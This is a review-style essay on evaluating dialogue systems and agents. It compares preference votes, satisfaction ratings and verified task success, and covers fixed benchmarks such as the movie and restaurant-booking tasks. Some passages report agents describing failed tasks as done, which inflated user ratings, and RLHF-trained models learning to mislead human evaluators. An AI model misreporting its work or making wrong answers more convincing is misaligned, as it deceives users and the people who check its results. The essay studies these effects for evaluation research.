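Adjusting for length and formatting can remove real differences in quality, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily the correct one. A longer reply may win because it is more complete, and headings may help people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing both.

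The people who run such sites make limited claims for them. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site, says its leaderboard reflects users' relative preferences rather than performance on particular tasks. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues more generally that preference voting favours replies that seem helpful but does little to ensure they are correct, honest or safe.

Votes may be more informative when people judge finished work on their own problems. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who had uploaded their own data and received a complete analysis from each of two models. The voters had a real purpose and could inspect the code and files. Their most common reason for choosing an analysis was that it was more complete, and analyses with more figures and tables won more often, even after allowing for which models produced them.

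Sun and colleagues also had three language models judge 500 of the pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the models did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The models gave more weight to validated results and consistent numbers. More figures can make an analysis more useful to the person who asked for it, but they do not make its numbers right. The votes alone cannot show how often the preferred analysis was correct.

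## Satisfaction set against verified success

To compare ratings with success, researchers need both people's ratings of a conversation and a check of whether it achieved its goal. The preference votes and chat ratings described so far lack that check.

### A formula for satisfaction

In PARADISE, Walker and colleagues used callers' satisfaction to weigh task success against costs, such as the number of times the caller has to correct the system. Their formula for a system's performance is

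$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i), \qquad N(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma_x}.$$

Here $\kappa$ measures agreement with the scenario key, corrected for chance, and each $c_i$ is a cost. The function $N$ converts every measure into standard deviations from its average, so the tester can compare seconds with numbers of utterances. The tester collects satisfaction ratings from the callers and uses linear regression to find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict those ratings. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a rise of one standard deviation in success predicts a rise of 0.4 standard deviations in satisfaction, with costs held constant.

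If callers do not notice failures, $\alpha$, the weight on task success, will be close to zero, and a system's PARADISE score will barely depend on whether it succeeds. Deriu and colleagues report that task success and the number of repetitions were both significant predictors of user satisfaction in the PARADISE regression. But Walker and colleagues used invented data throughout their 1997 paper, so the result illustrates the method without testing it.

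Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, fitted the formula to conversations with real users. They asked programmers to check whether a health-records program met requirements drawn from a US privacy law, such as having procedures for creating passwords. The programmers questioned GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, which had to assess how fully the program met each requirement, explain why, and identify where in the code. The programmers agreed with the assistant in 91% to 94% of their ratings, depending on which part of the answer they were rating.

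Two experts had worked out the correct answers beforehand. Compared with those answers, the assistant scored 0.38 for its verdicts and 0.20 for the code locations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. In one case it cited code for resetting passwords as evidence that the program could create them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

The regression started with 21 possible predictors and 32 conversations, and the researchers removed the least significant predictor at each step until three remained. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant gave shorter replies, supplied information in fewer turns and took the initiative more often. Task success was the last predictor they removed, with a p-value of 0.134. With so few conversations, the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect. The measure of success is also puzzling, because its values go up to 1.80 and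 $\kappa$ cannot exceed 1. The gap between approval and accuracy is better evidence than this regression that users can be satisfied with wrong answers.

### One hundred and fifty customer-service conversations

The customer-service study by Bodhwani and colleagues is the most direct test. Its retail and airline tasks came from $\tau^2$-bench, which includes a program that checks whether the company's records end up as they should. Each simulated customer had one of six temperaments, such as courteous, rude or anxious. Three annotators read 150 of the conversations without knowing which had succeeded and rated satisfaction from 1 to 7. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.79.

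The published counts give the following breakdown, where an average rating of at least 5 counts as satisfied.

| Panel's verdict | Succeeded | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The 57.5% comes from only 40 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 73%. The correlation between satisfaction and success is more informative because it uses all 150 conversations and the full range of ratings. It was −0.147, with an interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01. Satisfaction therefore had no useful positive relationship with success in this sample, and may have had a slightly negative one.

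The annotators also rated the agents' respect, clarity and helpfulness, and said whether they would return. None of these ratings predicted success either. Of the conversations they rated helpful, 63.3% had failed. The five ratings were strongly correlated with one another, so they probably all reflect one general impression of how pleasant the conversation was.

In one conversation, a customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent listed the options and said it had made both changes. The panel gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, but the agent had left one of the pending orders unchanged, so the task failed.

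Bodhwani and colleagues told the panel's annotators to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The annotators saw only the messages the customer would have seen. Their ratings therefore show that a good impression is a poor guide to success, but they do not show how well the same people would have found the failures if asked to look for them.

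### Judges that can see the records

Bodhwani and colleagues also used language models as judges, with two sets of instructions. They told the satisfaction-only judge to act as a shopper and gave it only the visible messages. They also gave the informed judge the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it had sent to the company's systems, and told it to put following company policy and resolving the task ahead of politeness. Both judges scored about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents, with each combination of language model and setting counted as a separate agent.

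| Judge | Failures among conversations it rated highly | Failures among all conversations | Chance of scoring a success above a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction-only | 32.7% | 40.2% | 49% |
| Informed | 20.0% | 40.2% | 73% |

The last column is for a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, so a judge that guessed would reach 50%.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence rather than on the model's ability. This is plausible, because a judge that sees the tool calls can check which orders the agent actually changed.

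The two judges also answered different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence. A conversation from a separate set of math lessons suggests that the question matters too. A student asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The human rater gave the conversation 10 out of 10 and the informed judge gave it 1 out of 7, although it contained everything needed to spot the mistake.

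A judge with access to the records can still miss a failure. The informed judge gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, although it could inspect the tool calls. Its 20.0% failure rate is also not directly comparable with the panel's 57.5%, because it comes from a different, larger set of conversations. On the panel's set, 30 of the 63 conversations that the informed judge rated highly (47.6%) had failed. That is lower than the 57.3% failure rate for the whole set, but much higher than the informed judge's 20.0% on the larger set.

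The informed judge was far better at comparing agents than at judging single conversations. Its ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by success rate. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, it preferred the worse agent in only 0.9% of pairs. When they differed by less, it preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. These close pairs made up 55% of the comparisons among the stronger agents, the ones a developer is most likely to be choosing between.

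Some of those apparent mistakes may come from sampling error in the success rates. Each rate has a standard error of about three or four points, so a difference of less than ten points can easily be due to chance. Averaging four judges' scores did not help, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close halved the error rate, to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

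Even the satisfaction-only judge was useful for comparing very different agents. In pairs with a large difference in success, it preferred the worse agent about 10% of the time. Averaging over many conversations seems to help satisfaction ratings, as it helped BLEU. Average satisfaction can show that one agent is much better than another, even if a high rating for a single conversation is almost no evidence that the customer got what they wanted.

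### Where satisfaction follows progress

Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) found a clearer relationship in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*. They studied an assistant that guided Amazon Alexa users through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. They collected about 30,000 conversations over 12 months, and users rated more than 5,000 of them from 1 to 5.

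| How far the user got | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Did not start a task | 3.05 |
| Started a task | 3.84 |
| Completed a task | 4.17 |

The middle row includes the users who went on to finish. These were real users with their own reasons for asking, so the result is important to weigh against the customer-service study. The groups differ greatly, but progress only weakly predicts any one person's rating. The correlation between completing a task and the rating was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in the ranked ratings.

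A conversation counted as complete if it reached its final stage. Nobody checked whether the user succeeded at the task itself, such as baking a cake or putting up a shelf. The result also does not show that completing a task made users happier, because users who disliked the assistant may have left early. Only one in six conversations received a rating, and the ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so people with strong opinions were probably more likely to leave one.

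In *PIPA*, Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer agents that complete more tasks. They showed 16 participants, mostly graduate students or people at that level, a customer's goal and two complete conversations about it, each between a different agent and a language model playing the customer. The participants chose the conversation they found more satisfactory from the customer's point of view, or said they had no preference.

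In the retail comparison, the two agents had the same average on measures that covered both their intermediate steps and the outcome. One completed 36% of its tasks and the other 15%, and participants preferred the more successful agent significantly more often. In the airline comparison, both agents completed 26% of their tasks, and participants preferred the one with the higher average. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned conciseness and successful completion.

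These participants had more help recognising success than the panel in the customer-service study. They knew the customer's goal and were told that completing the task could make a conversation more satisfactory. Kim and colleagues selected the agents by their overall completion rates and did not report how often the preferred conversation in a pair was the one that had succeeded. The study therefore supports using informed preferences to compare agents, but it does not contradict the finding that a pleasant conversation may have failed.

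### Users and onlookers

The customer-service panel were onlookers, while the Alexa ratings came from people who had used the assistant. Users know what they wanted and may later learn whether they got it, so their ratings could be more closely related to success.

Users and outside annotators give different ratings. Ferreira and colleagues asked three annotators to rate 100 of the Alexa conversations from the user's point of view. The annotators' ratings correlated well with one another (0.70) but poorly with the users' own (0.24). They were also lower, averaging 2.7 compared with the users' 3.4. High agreement among annotators, such as the 0.79 in the customer-service study, is therefore no evidence that customers would give the same ratings.

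*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch when 31 people discussed sleep, fitness and other everyday concerns with five automated coaches. The participants' ratings of their 155 conversations differed considerably from those of health experts who read them. The coach that users most often ranked first did best on substance, such as understanding their purpose and making relevant recommendations, while another coach did best on style, so a pleasant manner does not fully explain users' preferences. Nobody checked whether the advice worked, so it is unclear whether the users or the experts were better judges of it.

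The difference between users and onlookers does not explain everything, since the programmers who approved of Copilot's wrong answers had asked it the questions themselves. Taking part in a conversation helps a user judge whether it succeeded only if the user learns something about the outcome.

### Failures that users cannot see

A cook can see whether the assistant has reached the last step of a recipe. A customer cannot see whether a shop has changed an order until a confirmation or a parcel arrives. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a share $f$ of conversations fail and that customers do not notice a share $h$ of those failures. Customers who believe that the task succeeded are satisfied with probability $a$, and customers who know that it failed are satisfied with probability $b$. If every real success is visible, the share of satisfied customers whose task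 failed is

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{satisfied}) = \frac{f\,[ha + (1-h)b]}{(1-f)\,a + f\,[ha + (1-h)b]}.$$

With the customer-service sample's failure rate of 57.3%, and assuming that $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.2, the share of satisfied customers whose task failed is 25% if customers notice every failure, 46% if they notice half, and 57.3% if they notice none. The last figure is the same as for all customers, which is almost exactly what Bodhwani and colleagues found. Their larger set of conversations also suggests that failures are often hard to spot, since 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally instead of breaking off.

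In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured user satisfaction before and after revealing the outcome of the task. They tested nine language models as computer-use agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, simulated the users by playing 44 people of different ages, incomes and levels of expertise. It phrased each request as that person would, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5.

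Simulated users' satisfaction became a much better guide to success once they had evidence of the outcome. On tasks that required a change to a website, such as sending an email or placing an order, the users at first believed that the agent had done what they asked in 56% of the 800 failed runs. After they saw what had changed on the site, that figure fell to 27%, and their average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39. The chance that they rated a successful run above a failed one rose from 62% to 76%.

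Some runs counted as failures were not failures from the user's point of view. The program checked the site for completion of the original task, but some simulated users had asked to review a draft or to complete the last step themselves. In one example, a user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the user rated it 5 out of 5, but the program recorded a failure because there was no offer.

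Li and colleagues separated such cases in 343 runs where a model did worse than it had with the original wording of the request.

| What happened | Runs | Thought it was done, before seeing the site | Thought it was done, after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped as the user had asked | 138 | 62% | 7% | 3.69 | 1.86 |
| Another failure, misreported by the agent | 75 | 55% | 33% | 3.47 | 2.63 |
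| Another failure, reported accurately | 130 | 41% | 24% | 3.13 | 2.31 |

The drop in the first row is misleading. The simulated user still had the original instruction when it gave its second rating, and apparently judged the result against that instruction rather than its own later request to stop. The other two rows are better evidence that hidden failures inflate satisfaction. In those rows, agents that described a failure inaccurately received higher ratings at first, which suggests that misreporting raises initial ratings. With so few runs, that difference could be partly due to chance, and the failures that agents misreport may differ in other ways from those they report accurately.

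Misreporting was even more common on tasks that required finding information. Among the runs that did worse than with the original wording, the agent's final reply was inconsistent with the outcome in 45% of information tasks, compared with 26% of tasks that changed a website.

Some fully successful runs also received low ratings. Simulated users put requests in their own words, and the agent met every requirement of the task in 646 runs. The users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of these runs and a rating of 3 or lower to 25.9%. When the agent received the original instruction instead, a rater with no personal profile gave the top rating to 84.1% of fully successful runs. A user can want things that the program does not check. In one partly successful run, for example, a user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent met three of the four requirements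 but answered with a list of options, and the user rated it 2 out of 5.

These figures are based on ratings from a language model simulating a user. Two human annotators rated 990 of the results, and each gave exactly the same rating as the simulated user only about 37% of the time, though each was within one point in almost 80% of cases. The before-and-after comparison is useful because the run stays the same and only what the rater knows about it changes, but real customers might respond more or less strongly.

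### Which conversations researchers sample

Hidden failures can explain why satisfaction is unrelated to success, but not why the customer-service correlation was slightly negative. The choice of conversations may help explain the negative correlation. The panel's sample appears to come from 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bodhwani and colleagues had deliberately weakened four of them, for example by limiting the length of their messages or the number of steps they could take.

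The panel noticed some of the damage, giving average ratings of 4.17 to the eight working versions and 3.35 to the four crippled ones. But one crippled version, which could take only six steps, averaged 4.64 without completing any tasks. Its individual messages were helpful, but the conversation stopped before it could make the required changes. Having many such conversations in a sample makes satisfaction look less informative than it would be for the agents customers normally meet.

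Since the panel preferred the working versions on average, the negative correlation probably comes from differences between conversations with the same version. One possible reason is that company policy sometimes requires an agent to refuse a request, though Bodhwani and colleagues do not test this explanation. A correct refusal counts as a success but may annoy the customer, while a customer may warmly thank an agent that breaks the rules.

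The mix of tasks also seems to matter. In one comparison that used only retail tasks, 68% of all conversations failed, compared with 53% of those that the satisfaction-only judge rated highly. When a different language model played the customers, the figures were 79% and 70%. Bodhwani and colleagues rightly emphasise that these failure rates are much too high for a test that decides which agent to release. But in both cases, highly rated conversations failed less often. The broader claim that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success therefore fits the human panel's sample better than customer service in general.

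Satisfaction ratings also vary with customers' temperaments, regardless of whether the agent succeeds. Agents succeeded with 38% of anxious customers and 38% of skeptical ones, but the satisfaction-only judge's average ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. An agent tested mostly on easygoing customers could therefore seem more successful than it is.

### Training on approval

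Training a system to earn approval can also change the relationship between satisfaction and success. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward depends on how people compare or rate a model's answers. If people approve of a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one, a model can increase its reward by becoming more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment on this effect. Over 150 hours of work, people evaluated a model's answers before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After the training, the evaluators were more likely to accept wrong answers. This happened even though the researchers used widely accepted rewards and had not designed them to encourage deception.

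Later studies of conversations have found conditions in which the same thing could happen, although they did not train models to test it. In Li and colleagues' study, simulated users rated failures higher when the agent misreported them. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an assistant with their satisfaction formula, which rewards brevity and initiative but has no term for correctness. They say that doing so would make wrong answers more convincing instead of making answers more accurate.

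Training on a measure of success has risks too. One MultiWOZ network trained this way replied with strings of placeholders. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using satisfaction and success together, since a customer may care about both. To limit the cost, they suggest a full check against the records whenever developers change the judge or the simulated customer, or choose between agents of similar quality. Between these checks, developers can use the informed judge, which costs about 60 cents per decision, for the comparisons on which it has proved reliable.

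## Fixed test sets with checkable answers

Researchers can automate tests for success by fixing the right answers in advance and having a program mark the replies. Dodge and colleagues built such a test about movies in 2015, and Bordes and colleagues built one about restaurant bookings in 2016.

### Four tasks about movies

The table gives one item from each of the movie tasks.

| Task | What the user writes | Recorded answer | Score |
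|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | "Who directed the film White Elephant?" | Pablo Trapero | hits@1 |
| Recommendation | Seven movies the user likes, including Heat and Fight Club, and a request for another | Ocean's Eleven | hits@100 |
| Mix of both, in three exchanges | Six favourite movies and a request for a fantasy movie; then "Who directed that?"; then a request for something more like Tim Burton | Jumanji; Joe Johnston; Big Fish | hits@10 |
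| Reddit replies | A complaint that the Terminator movies are bad, even the second | A comment that the second was still pretty cool | hits@10 |

For the factual questions, Dodge and colleagues took questions that people had written and swapped in other names from a database of about 15,000 movies. The recommendations come from real ratings on the website MovieLens. They picked a random user, listed one to eight movies the user had rated 5 out of 5, and used another of that user's top-rated movies as the answer. The Reddit items are real discussions from the site's movie forum.

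Systems do not write sentences in this test. They rank possible answers, and the score, hits@k, is the share of items for which the recorded answer is among the top $k$:

$$\text{hits@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,r_i \le k\,].$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $r_i$ is the position of the recorded answer in the system's ranking for item $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the Reddit test, the system ranks the actual reply among 10,000 comments from elsewhere, so random guessing would give a hits@10 of 0.1%.

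The recommendation task uses a generous $k$ of 100 because many of the roughly 11,000 movies could suit a given user. A movie the user would love but never rated still counts as wrong, so Dodge and colleagues treat the score as a lower bound. They could have paid people to judge every suggestion, but then the test would no longer be automatic.

### Looking up the answer

The most successful general design was the memory network, which keeps a list of short texts, or memories, and gives more weight to those relevant to the user's latest message. In the movie tasks, the memories are the earlier messages and any database facts that share a fairly uncommon word with the recent ones. The network turns the latest message into a vector $u$ and each memory into a vector $m_i$ by adding up learned vectors for their words. It then computes

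$$p_i = \frac{e^{u^\top m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u^\top m_j}}, \qquad o = R\sum_i p_i m_i, \qquad q = u + o,$$

where $R$ is a learned matrix. The weights $p_i$ add up to 1, and memories that match the message best get the largest. Finally, the network ranks the possible answers by how well their own vectors match $q$. If somebody asks who directed White Elephant, the fact that names Pablo Trapero should get a large weight and push his name up the ranking. The network can also repeat the lookup with $q$ in place of $u$, and researchers call each round a hop.

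Dodge and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, a type of language model. The LSTM reads and predicts text word by word, as many end-to-end dialog systems of the time did. They also tested a simpler word-embedding model, which works like a memory network without the memories, and a specialist method for each task except the mix. The scores are percentages.

| System | Factual questions | Recommendation | Mix | Reddit |
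|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.5 | 27.1 | 19.9 | 11.8 |
| Word embeddings | 50.9 | 29.2 | 65.9 | 27.6 |
| Memory network | 79.3 | 28.6 | 81.7 | 29.2 |
| Specialist method | 90.7 | 19.2 | – | 23.7 |

On recommendation, the LSTM scored about the same as the other two general designs and higher than the specialist method. On factual questions, it scored 73 points below the memory network and 84 below a dedicated question-answering system. Testing only recommendation would not have revealed this weakness. Dodge and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well enough on recommendation because working with a list of similar movies resembles ordinary text prediction.

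The LSTM had no access to the database, so its 6.5% does not fairly measure how well such a network could use facts if it had them. But the missing facts are a problem for customers who want them, whatever the cause, and the test detected this failure without anyone having to read a reply.

Dodge and colleagues did not compute BLEU for the same systems, so these results do not show that BLEU would have missed the gap. The LSTM also did poorly at chat, not only at goals. It came last on the Reddit task, even though its builders had thought its perplexity of about 105 was reasonable.

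A comparison in the appendix supports their argument better. On Reddit, the memory network scored 29.2% with the movie database and 29.6% without it. Even when the message and the reply both mentioned known movies or people, it scored 56.4% with the database and 57.0% without it. Scores for choosing the reply that fits a discussion therefore did not show whether the system had the facts.

The choice of $k$ can change the ranking. The question-answering system led the memory network on hits@1, but the memory network was slightly ahead on hits@10, at 91.8% to 91.0%. The word-embedding model scored 51% on hits@1 and 83% on hits@10. Someone who asks for a director wants one name, so hits@1 measures success more closely.

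Fixed answers also make weaknesses easy to locate. The word-embedding model found the right movie for 79% of questions about an actor but the right year for only 3.4% of questions about a release date. The memory network answered 87.3% of the release-date questions correctly. In the three-exchange task, the LSTM's hits@10 fell from 35% on the opening recommendation to 14% on the factual question and 9% on the final request, which depends on both earlier exchanges.

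Dodge and colleagues consider it most important that a single model handle all four tasks. Training on all four at once raised the memory network's score on factual questions to 83.5% but lowered its other scores by two to three points. The word-embedding model's Reddit score fell from 27.6% to 14.5%.

Passing all four tasks would still not have shown that a system can hold a goal-oriented conversation because, as Bordes and colleagues objected, the system never has to ask for anything.

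### Five tasks about restaurants

Bordes and colleagues wrote a simulator that generates conversations between a customer and a restaurant booking system. Each customer wants a certain cuisine, city, price range and party size, such as an expensive British restaurant in London for six. The simulator fills these details into 43 sentence patterns for the customer and 20 for the system.

| Task | What the system has to do | Average replies per dialog |
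|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue a database call | Ask for any missing details, then send the search command | 7 |
| 2. Update the call | Change the command each time the customer changes the request | 10 |
| 3. Display options | Offer the matching restaurants from the highest rating down until the customer accepts one | 10 |
| 4. Give extra information | Supply the restaurant's phone number, address or both | 4 |
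| 5. Conduct a full dialog | All of the above | 18 |

For the London customer, the search command is "api_call british london six expensive", and a command with any detail wrong counts as a wrong reply. At each turn, the system chooses its next reply or command from 4,212 candidates. Each task has 1,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for testing, and no request appears in both sets.

There are two scores. Let $D$ be the number of dialogs and $T_d$ the number of system replies in dialog $d$, and let $c_{dt}$ be 1 if reply $t$ in that dialog is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

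$$\text{per-response accuracy} = \frac{\sum_d \sum_t c_{dt}}{\sum_d T_d}, \qquad \text{per-dialog accuracy} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \prod_t c_{dt}.$$

Per-response accuracy is the share of single replies that are correct, and per-dialog accuracy is the share of dialogs with no wrong reply. Bordes and colleagues use per-dialog accuracy to track whether the system achieves the goal, since one wrong reply can lose a booking. The table shows per-dialog accuracy in brackets after per-response accuracy.

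| Task | Word embeddings | Memory network | Memory network with type matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue a call | 100 (100) | 99.9 (99.6) | 100 (100) |
| 2. Update the call | 68.4 (0) | 100 (100) | 98.3 (83.9) |
| 3. Display options | 64.9 (0) | 74.9 (2.0) | 74.9 (0) |
| 4. Extra information | 57.2 (0) | 59.5 (3.0) | 100 (100) |
| 5. Full dialog | 75.4 (0) | 96.1 (49.4) | 93.4 (19.7) |

Type matching flags candidates that contain, for example, an address that also occurs in the conversation or the search results. It solved Task 4, where the plain memory network had confused one address with another. In one example, a customer asks for the address of the restaurant they just booked, and the network answers "here it is" with the address of a different restaurant. The reply is fluent and fits the conversation, so a rater without the database would have no reason to mark it down, but the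 program that scores the test marks it wrong.

Task 3 requires the system to sort restaurants by rating, and neither version learned to do this. In one case, the network named the right restaurant while giving almost no weight to the ratings, which Bordes and colleagues attributed to luck. Most of the network's replies in this task were correct, but it completed only 2% of the dialogs without a mistake.

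### How small error rates add up

A system that gets 96.1% of its replies right sounds close to finished, but a full booking takes 18 replies on average. If each reply is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of $T$ correct replies in a row is $p^T$, and

$$0.961^{18} \approx 0.49.$$

The memory network got 49.4% of full dialogs right, almost exactly as predicted.

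Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same calculation for long tasks by language models. They solve it for the number of steps that a system completes without error with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.961$, this gives about 17 replies. Raising $p$ to 0.99 gives 69, and raising it to 0.999 gives 693. Small gains in $p$ near 1 therefore matter far more than they appear to. To get every reply right in 90% of 18-reply bookings, a system needs to get about 99.4% of its replies right.

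The formula is less accurate for the memory network with type matching. From the network's per-response accuracy of 93.4%, it predicts that 29% of dialogs will be entirely right, but the actual figure was 19.7%. Real mistakes are not independent, and the same per-response accuracy can produce very different shares of perfect dialogs. Suppose every dialog has 18 replies and 3.9% of all replies are wrong, an average of 0.70 per dialog. Then 30% of dialogs are perfect if none contains more than one mistake, and 96.1% are perfect if the mistakes are all in dialogs where every reply is wrong.

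Per-dialog accuracy falls below the prediction when mistakes are spread across dialogs more evenly than they would be by chance. This happens if a system keeps failing at a step that most conversations include. In Task 4, the plain memory network got 59.5% of replies right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, 12.5% of dialogs would have been entirely correct, but only 3.0% were. Every customer in that task asks for a phone number or an address, and the network confused these details.

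Later results for full dialogs fit the formula better. In *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks*, Liu and Perez (2016) added learned gates that control how much of each lookup the network uses. With type matching, the network got 98.0% of replies and 72.5% of dialogs right, where the formula predicts 70% of dialogs. In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Multiple Answers*, Rajendran, Ganhotra and colleagues (2018) retrained an ordinary memory network with type matching. It got 98.8% of replies and 81.5% of dialogs right, where the formula predicts 80% of dialogs.

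Bordes and colleagues had used much the same design and completed only 19.7% of the dialogs. A fixed test set makes scoring repeatable, but the result still depends on how a team trains its network and how many attempts it chooses from.

### Checks on real conversations

Good results in a simulation may not carry over to real customers, so Bordes and colleagues repeated the comparison on two sets of real conversations. For the first, called Task 6, they converted the calls from the second dialog-state tracking competition into the format of their own tasks and added search commands. The second was about 4,000 chats from an online concierge service whose human staff book restaurants. The table gives per-response accuracy in percent.

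| Method | Simulated full dialogs | Converted calls | Concierge chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that shares most words with the conversation | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Reply to the most similar past message | 57.1 | 21.9 | 13.4 |
| Word embeddings | 75.4 | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Memory network | 96.1 | 41.1 | 16.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 100 | 33.3 | – |

The memory network got no complete dialog right on the converted calls, and it got 1.2% right on the concierge chats, or about five of 402. Scoring on the concierge chats was lenient, because the system was marked correct if the recorded reply was among its top ten.

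Bordes and colleagues argue that the simulation is still a useful stand-in for real data, because the methods rank in the same order on all three sets. This holds for the four methods that work from past conversations or word matches. Results from later networks also support the argument. *Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) lists four successive designs that scored 77.7%, 79.4%, 96.0% and 100% on simulated dialogs with unfamiliar restaurants. On the converted calls, the same designs scored 41.1%, 48.7%, 51.1% and between 53% and 56%, depending on the version.

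The size of a lead carries over to real data much less well than the order of the systems. Word embeddings beat reusing the reply to the most similar message by 18 points in the simulation but by only about one point on real data. The hand-written rules and the memory network swapped ranks, which suggests that the order holds only among systems that learn from examples.

The real-data scores also measure agreement with what the original system or employee said next. Nobody checked whether a customer would have got a table. The concierge data do not include search results, so a program could not check whether a restaurant had space. The claim that the ranking carries over therefore applies to predicting replies in real conversations, not to success with real customers.

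### When only one reply counts as right

In one concierge chat, a customer asked about the earliest availability and the employee answered "i'll check". The memory network's five highest-ranked replies were "i'm on it", "i'll find out", "i'll take a look", "i'll check" and "i'll check into it". Only the fourth counts as correct, although all five mean the same thing. Bordes and colleagues introduced the top-ten rule for this reason.

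Exact matching is a stricter version of the comparison that BLEU makes. It has the same weakness and, unlike BLEU, gives no partial credit for shared words. It works in the simulation because the system there always uses the same words for the same purpose and asks for missing details in a fixed order: cuisine, location, party size, then price.

Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, compared matching against recorded replies with human judgment on real data. Their system matched the recorded reply at 52.8% of turns in the converted calls, while ten users judged 73.6% of its replies appropriate. In some cases, the system correctly searched for an expensive Italian restaurant in the south of town, while the recorded system had first asked the caller to confirm the area. The search arguably saved the caller a step, but it was counted as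 a mismatch.

Williams and colleagues point out that scores on these calls are also low because the organisers of the original competition deliberately used different dialog strategies in the training and test calls. A network that learns to imitate the training strategy loses points whenever the test strategy calls for a different action, even if both actions would serve the caller equally well.

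Dodge and colleagues claim that passing is "necessary, but not sufficient". This seems right for a question with one correct answer, such as who directed a film, but it is too strong for any test that rejects good replies, because a useful system could fail it. A low score on the converted calls therefore does not show that a system would fail to find callers a restaurant.

A test can accept several replies if the testers know which ones are valid. Rajendran and colleagues changed the simulator so that the system may ask for missing details in any order and several restaurants may share a rating. Their scoring program accepts any valid next reply. They used 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 resulting conversations for training, and the memory network's per-dialog accuracy fell from 81.5% to 30.3%.

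The new scoring is more lenient, so unfair marking cannot explain the fall. The network had to learn from conversations that took different routes to the same goal, and it had seen few of the possible routes. It reached 63.9% when trained on the full set. Rajendran and colleagues raised the score from 30.3% to 47.3% with a method that learns partly by trial and error and is rewarded for any valid reply. The fixed order in the original tasks had made booking a table look much easier to learn than it is.

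### Scripted customers

The simulated customers are as regular as the system, and never hesitate or correct themselves in mid-sentence. *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon, 2017) added hesitations, corrections and restarts to Task 1, so that a customer might ask for French food and then change it to Spanish. About 21% of the customers' messages contained a correction, 40% a hesitation and 5% a restart.

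A memory network trained on the clean conversations sent the right search command every time on those, but only 28% of the time on the altered ones. Training on altered conversations raised this to 53%, and even 100,000 of them raised it to only 80.5%. A hand-built parser that reads word by word scored 100% on both versions, so the altered requests were still clear.

Shalyminov and colleagues counted only the final search commands. *Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data* (2017) warns that the overall share of correct replies can be misleading, because memory networks that predicted many replies correctly were still very poor at producing the search commands. Per-response accuracy gives equal weight to a polite question about party size and the command that finds the restaurant. Scoring the command separately better indicates whether the customer will get what they asked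 for.

A related objection is that the five simulated tasks look trivial, since a hand-written program scores 100% on all of them. Bordes and colleagues reply that the tasks are meant to show where learning algorithms succeed and fail. The scores of 2% and 0% on Task 3 support this reply, because they revealed a specific inability to sort. But such scores are little evidence of whether a learned system is worth using, since a developer could write the rules for a simple booking service.

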